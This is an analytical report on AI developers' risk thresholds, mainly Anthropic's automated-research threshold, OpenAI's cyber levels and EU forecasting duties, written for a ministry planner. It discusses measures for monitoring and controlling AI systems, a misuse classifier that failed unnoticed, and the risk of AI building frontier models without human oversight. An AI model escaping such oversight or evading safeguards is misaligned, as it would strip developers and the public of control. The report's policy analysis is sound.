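Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. They cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, misaligned AI systems (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers cyber attacks, the harm the ministry fears most. Anthropic also writes that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

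The policy does set a reporting schedule. Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also has to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed.

### OpenAI's cyber levels

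On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first launch OpenAI had treated as High for cybersecurity, and the model's system card (the document that describes its tests and safeguards) presents the rating as a precaution. On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach Critical. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra*. It began releasing the model two days later, with a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

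A planner who acted on the February rating had almost seven months before the Critical one. But the February rating gave no date for reaching Critical, so nobody outside the company could tell from it whether that was months or years away. The August announcement was more specific, but it came only 25 days before the Critical rating and 27 days before the release. In that time the ministry could have disconnected its scanners from the internet, but it could have done very little about a network that takes two years to replace.

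It makes sense to treat a model as High before anyone has proved that it is, because a test result is closer to a minimum than a maximum estimate of what the model can do. But outsiders learn less from the label, since the model could be right at the threshold or well below it.

The two levels also seem close together. If time horizons on cyber tasks double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, they grow less than threefold in seven months. One case is weak evidence, but a planner who hears that a model is High should probably expect Critical within about a year, and start work that takes a long time without waiting for the next announcement.

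The levels provided no warning of the Hugging Face attack in July because they measure what a model is able to do, not what it is inclined to do. At the time, no OpenAI model had a cyber rating above High.

### Anthropic's line at twice the earlier pace

For automated research, Anthropic measures the speed of progress as well as what its models can do. The threshold counts as met if the models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts as met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which requires the following:

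- Anthropic observes or expects twice the earlier rate of progress. The new rate has to be double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
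- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The policy illustrates a doubled pace by starting from a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace fits two years of growth into one, so effective compute grows about 81-fold (9 × 9). If training compute still only triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years of tripling in one year and matches the threefold speed-up in algorithms from Cotra's argument.

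The cause need only be "plausible", but the speed threshold is high. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast in the past year as at the company's usual earlier pace. A comparison with its fastest earlier period could give a lower figure. METR's interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, also includes the threshold, so these scores alone can't show whether Anthropic had reached it.

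The words "observe or expect" bring forecasting into the rule, which is useful because observation alone can be slow to reveal a change in pace. Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year, and the error on each score is about three points either way. If the pace doubled tomorrow, the best model would take about two and a half months to rise three points above the old trend. A new risk report might then be six months away, and could describe the company as it stood a month before publication. The public might therefore not learn of the change until more than nine months after it began, when the company would have made as much progress as it would in about a year and a half at the old pace. The duty to report on a much riskier internal model could shorten this delay, but only after Anthropic had recognised the risk.

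### What Anthropic announced, and when

In its February risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section and agreed with the conclusion, but not because of the evidence in the report. It relied partly on its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and it did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. METR asked for leading indicators, evidence that changes before the results do.

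Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that the company thought AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not believe it had doubled the pace.

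METR also reviewed this section. It agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had crossed what METR calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". The judgement was close. METR's figure for the speed-up was 1.97, and Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

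The rest came out in the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing, which Zinner compared version by version:

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report: progress has sped up by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Prospectus: Anthropic may recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment: this has already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
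| 5 November | METR's review: Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by 15 July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2: this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment: Anthropic has met the threshold |

The last two statements can both be true because the system card concerns a single model, while the filing bases its finding on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". Cotra had gone further on 6 November, concluding from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the line.

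The framework gave eight days' warning, counting from the words "may imminently meet". The public was told "not reached" in the August report and "reached" 88 days later. If Anthropic did cross the line by 15 July, its finding came almost four months late.

The finding can also be read more favourably. A finding based on expectation is supposed to come before the event, so the rule will have worked as intended if the doubling shows up clearly only in 2027 models. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not describe because of redactions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the finding came early or late.

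Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’* quotes the original prospectus's admission that much of the evidence on acceleration comes from "lagging indicators", and that the company has limited ability to forecast or measure its own pace. If the developer can't forecast its own progress well with all the internal data, the ministry should not expect a precise date from a framework.

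### What happens when a company reaches its threshold

Under the policy, Anthropic can keep training new models after it reaches the line. At that point, it plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to check the logs for problems, test Claude's behaviour systematically, and find more weaknesses in its safeguards through internal attacks than its outside testers do. The policy separately recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

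External review also becomes required once a risk report covers models above the threshold and contains redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Before that, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, could ask for a review. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

Anthropic commits to delaying development only if it has or is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Judging this condition requires a forecast about competitors, which is difficult because they keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition is met.

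Until February 2026, a stricter version of the policy required the company to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive defended the change by arguing that unilateral commitments make little sense if competitors are "blazing ahead".

A hard trigger also affects the forecast. If reaching a line would halt a company's most valuable project, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that they haven't reached it. With milder consequences, they lose less by admitting that they have, and Anthropic made such an admission nine days before its shares began trading. But outsiders learn less from the admission, because they can't tell what will follow.

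UA.News reports in *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* that Anthropic does not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and that it is considering changes to the policy to preserve human control. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days after finishing each new frontier model before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

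Even the right threshold also won't prevent harm if the safeguard behind it isn't working. As ai.rud.is points out, Anthropic disclosed in the August report an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that filter out misuse, which the company hadn't noticed earlier.

### The European duty to estimate dates

The European Union asks for something closer to what the ministry needs. The safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but following it does not conclusively prove compliance.

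Each signatory divides the risks it has to manage into tiers and describes the safeguards each tier would need. Measure 1.1(2)(c) requires it to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose a company has four tiers for cyber attacks, and its best model is in tier two. It might estimate a 10% chance of a tier-three model by June 2027, 50% by March 2028 and 90% by the end of 2029. If tier-three models are dangerous to hospitals, a planner could use these dates to judge whether a two-year project to protect them would finish in time. A project started in December 2026 would end in December 2028, between the 50% and 90% dates, so the model would probably arrive first. A range without probabilities,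 such as "between 2027 and 2029", would also satisfy the measure, but it would be much less useful, and nobody could score it properly.

The Code has other forward-looking provisions. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and must consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the following year. They must also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as after a set amount of time or training compute. The Code suggests that they forecast trends in algorithmic efficiency, computing and data when gathering background information on a risk.

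The duty has several weaknesses. Companies define their own tiers, so two companies' estimates may refer to quite different abilities. A company with widely spaced tiers can honestly give a distant date, and one whose model has reached its top tier has no next tier to estimate a date for. If OpenAI had used its own cyber levels as tiers, it would have had to estimate a date for Critical after the February rating. That estimate could have been far more useful than the August announcement. After 1 September, OpenAI would have had no higher level to forecast.

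Measure 1.1 also doesn't require companies to score their earlier estimates for accuracy. They have to record how and why each version of the framework changed, so an official could work out how far the estimated dates had moved, but only at the EU's AI Office, which receives the unredacted framework within five working days. The measure doesn't give a health ministry the same access.

### Pooling the industry's forecasts

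The Code allows companies to base their estimates on forecasts they produce together. In March 2026 the taskforce of signatories discussed pooling anonymised forecasts from across the industry for this purpose.

Pooling developers' forecasts would help because each developer sees only its own unreleased models, and because a company may be more candid if its forecast is anonymous. But there are few frontier developers, so others might guess who gave the highest or lowest figure. Pooling also won't remove a bias that all the companies share, such as an interest in a late date. And the companies would first have to agree on a target, since an average of dates for different tiers would mean very little.

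The AI Office does not appear to have published a decision on the idea. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) summarises a later meeting on 17 July and does not mention forecasts. The meeting covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider advancing its models if competitors deploy potentially unsafe systems. The AI Office wanted companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. If many frameworks contain these clauses, a planner who forecasts when one company will hold back also has to forecast what its competitors will do.

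In the United States, President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to the ETV Bharat report. The most informative public statements about Anthropic's threshold came from its share prospectus, which was written for investors. Prospectuses are of limited use to the ministry, because a company that isn't selling shares doesn't have to publish one.

### What developers gain and lose by forecasting

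Only developers see the scores of unreleased models and the plans for the next training run, so they should be able to make the best forecasts. But they also have financial and other incentives to forecast too high or too low.

A forecast of fast progress can attract investment. In the filing where it declared the threshold met, Anthropic priced its shares at $70 to $78, which valued the company at up to about $1.02 trillion. It also reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Investors are more likely to pay for computing on that scale if they believe the models will keep improving quickly.

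A forecast of slow progress can delay safeguards, outside reviews and new laws. In a prospectus, legal pressure encourages companies to warn of risks, because omitting a known risk can be costly and adding a vague warning costs little. The phrase "may imminently meet" could therefore reflect a lawyer's caution as much as a researcher's estimate, though the warning proved right within eight days.

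Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the training delay. Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and it decides when its own security is good enough to go ahead. It had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, as a risk to investors, before presenting it as a safety measure after the listing. Tech Trenches accepts that something probably did move, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This assessment seems fair. The objection gives no good reason to think the delay is fake, but it shows that a planner can't confirm the delay or rely on it lasting.

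Outside reviewers can help only with what they are free to publish. McCandlish's worry about helping other developers go faster is reasonable, but a company could let others check its forecasts without revealing its methods. It could give dated forecasts of its future models' test scores to an outside body, which would publish only how accurate they were. Suppose the company gave an 80% range for each of its next four models, and at most one score fell inside its range. If the errors are independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than 3% of the time, so readers would know to widen the company's next range.

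Until something like this exists, the ministry should be careful with the phrase "below the threshold". In August, the phrase was used for a speed-up that METR estimated at 1.97, when the threshold was 2. The ministry would learn more by asking how far below the threshold a model is and how quickly that gap is shrinking.
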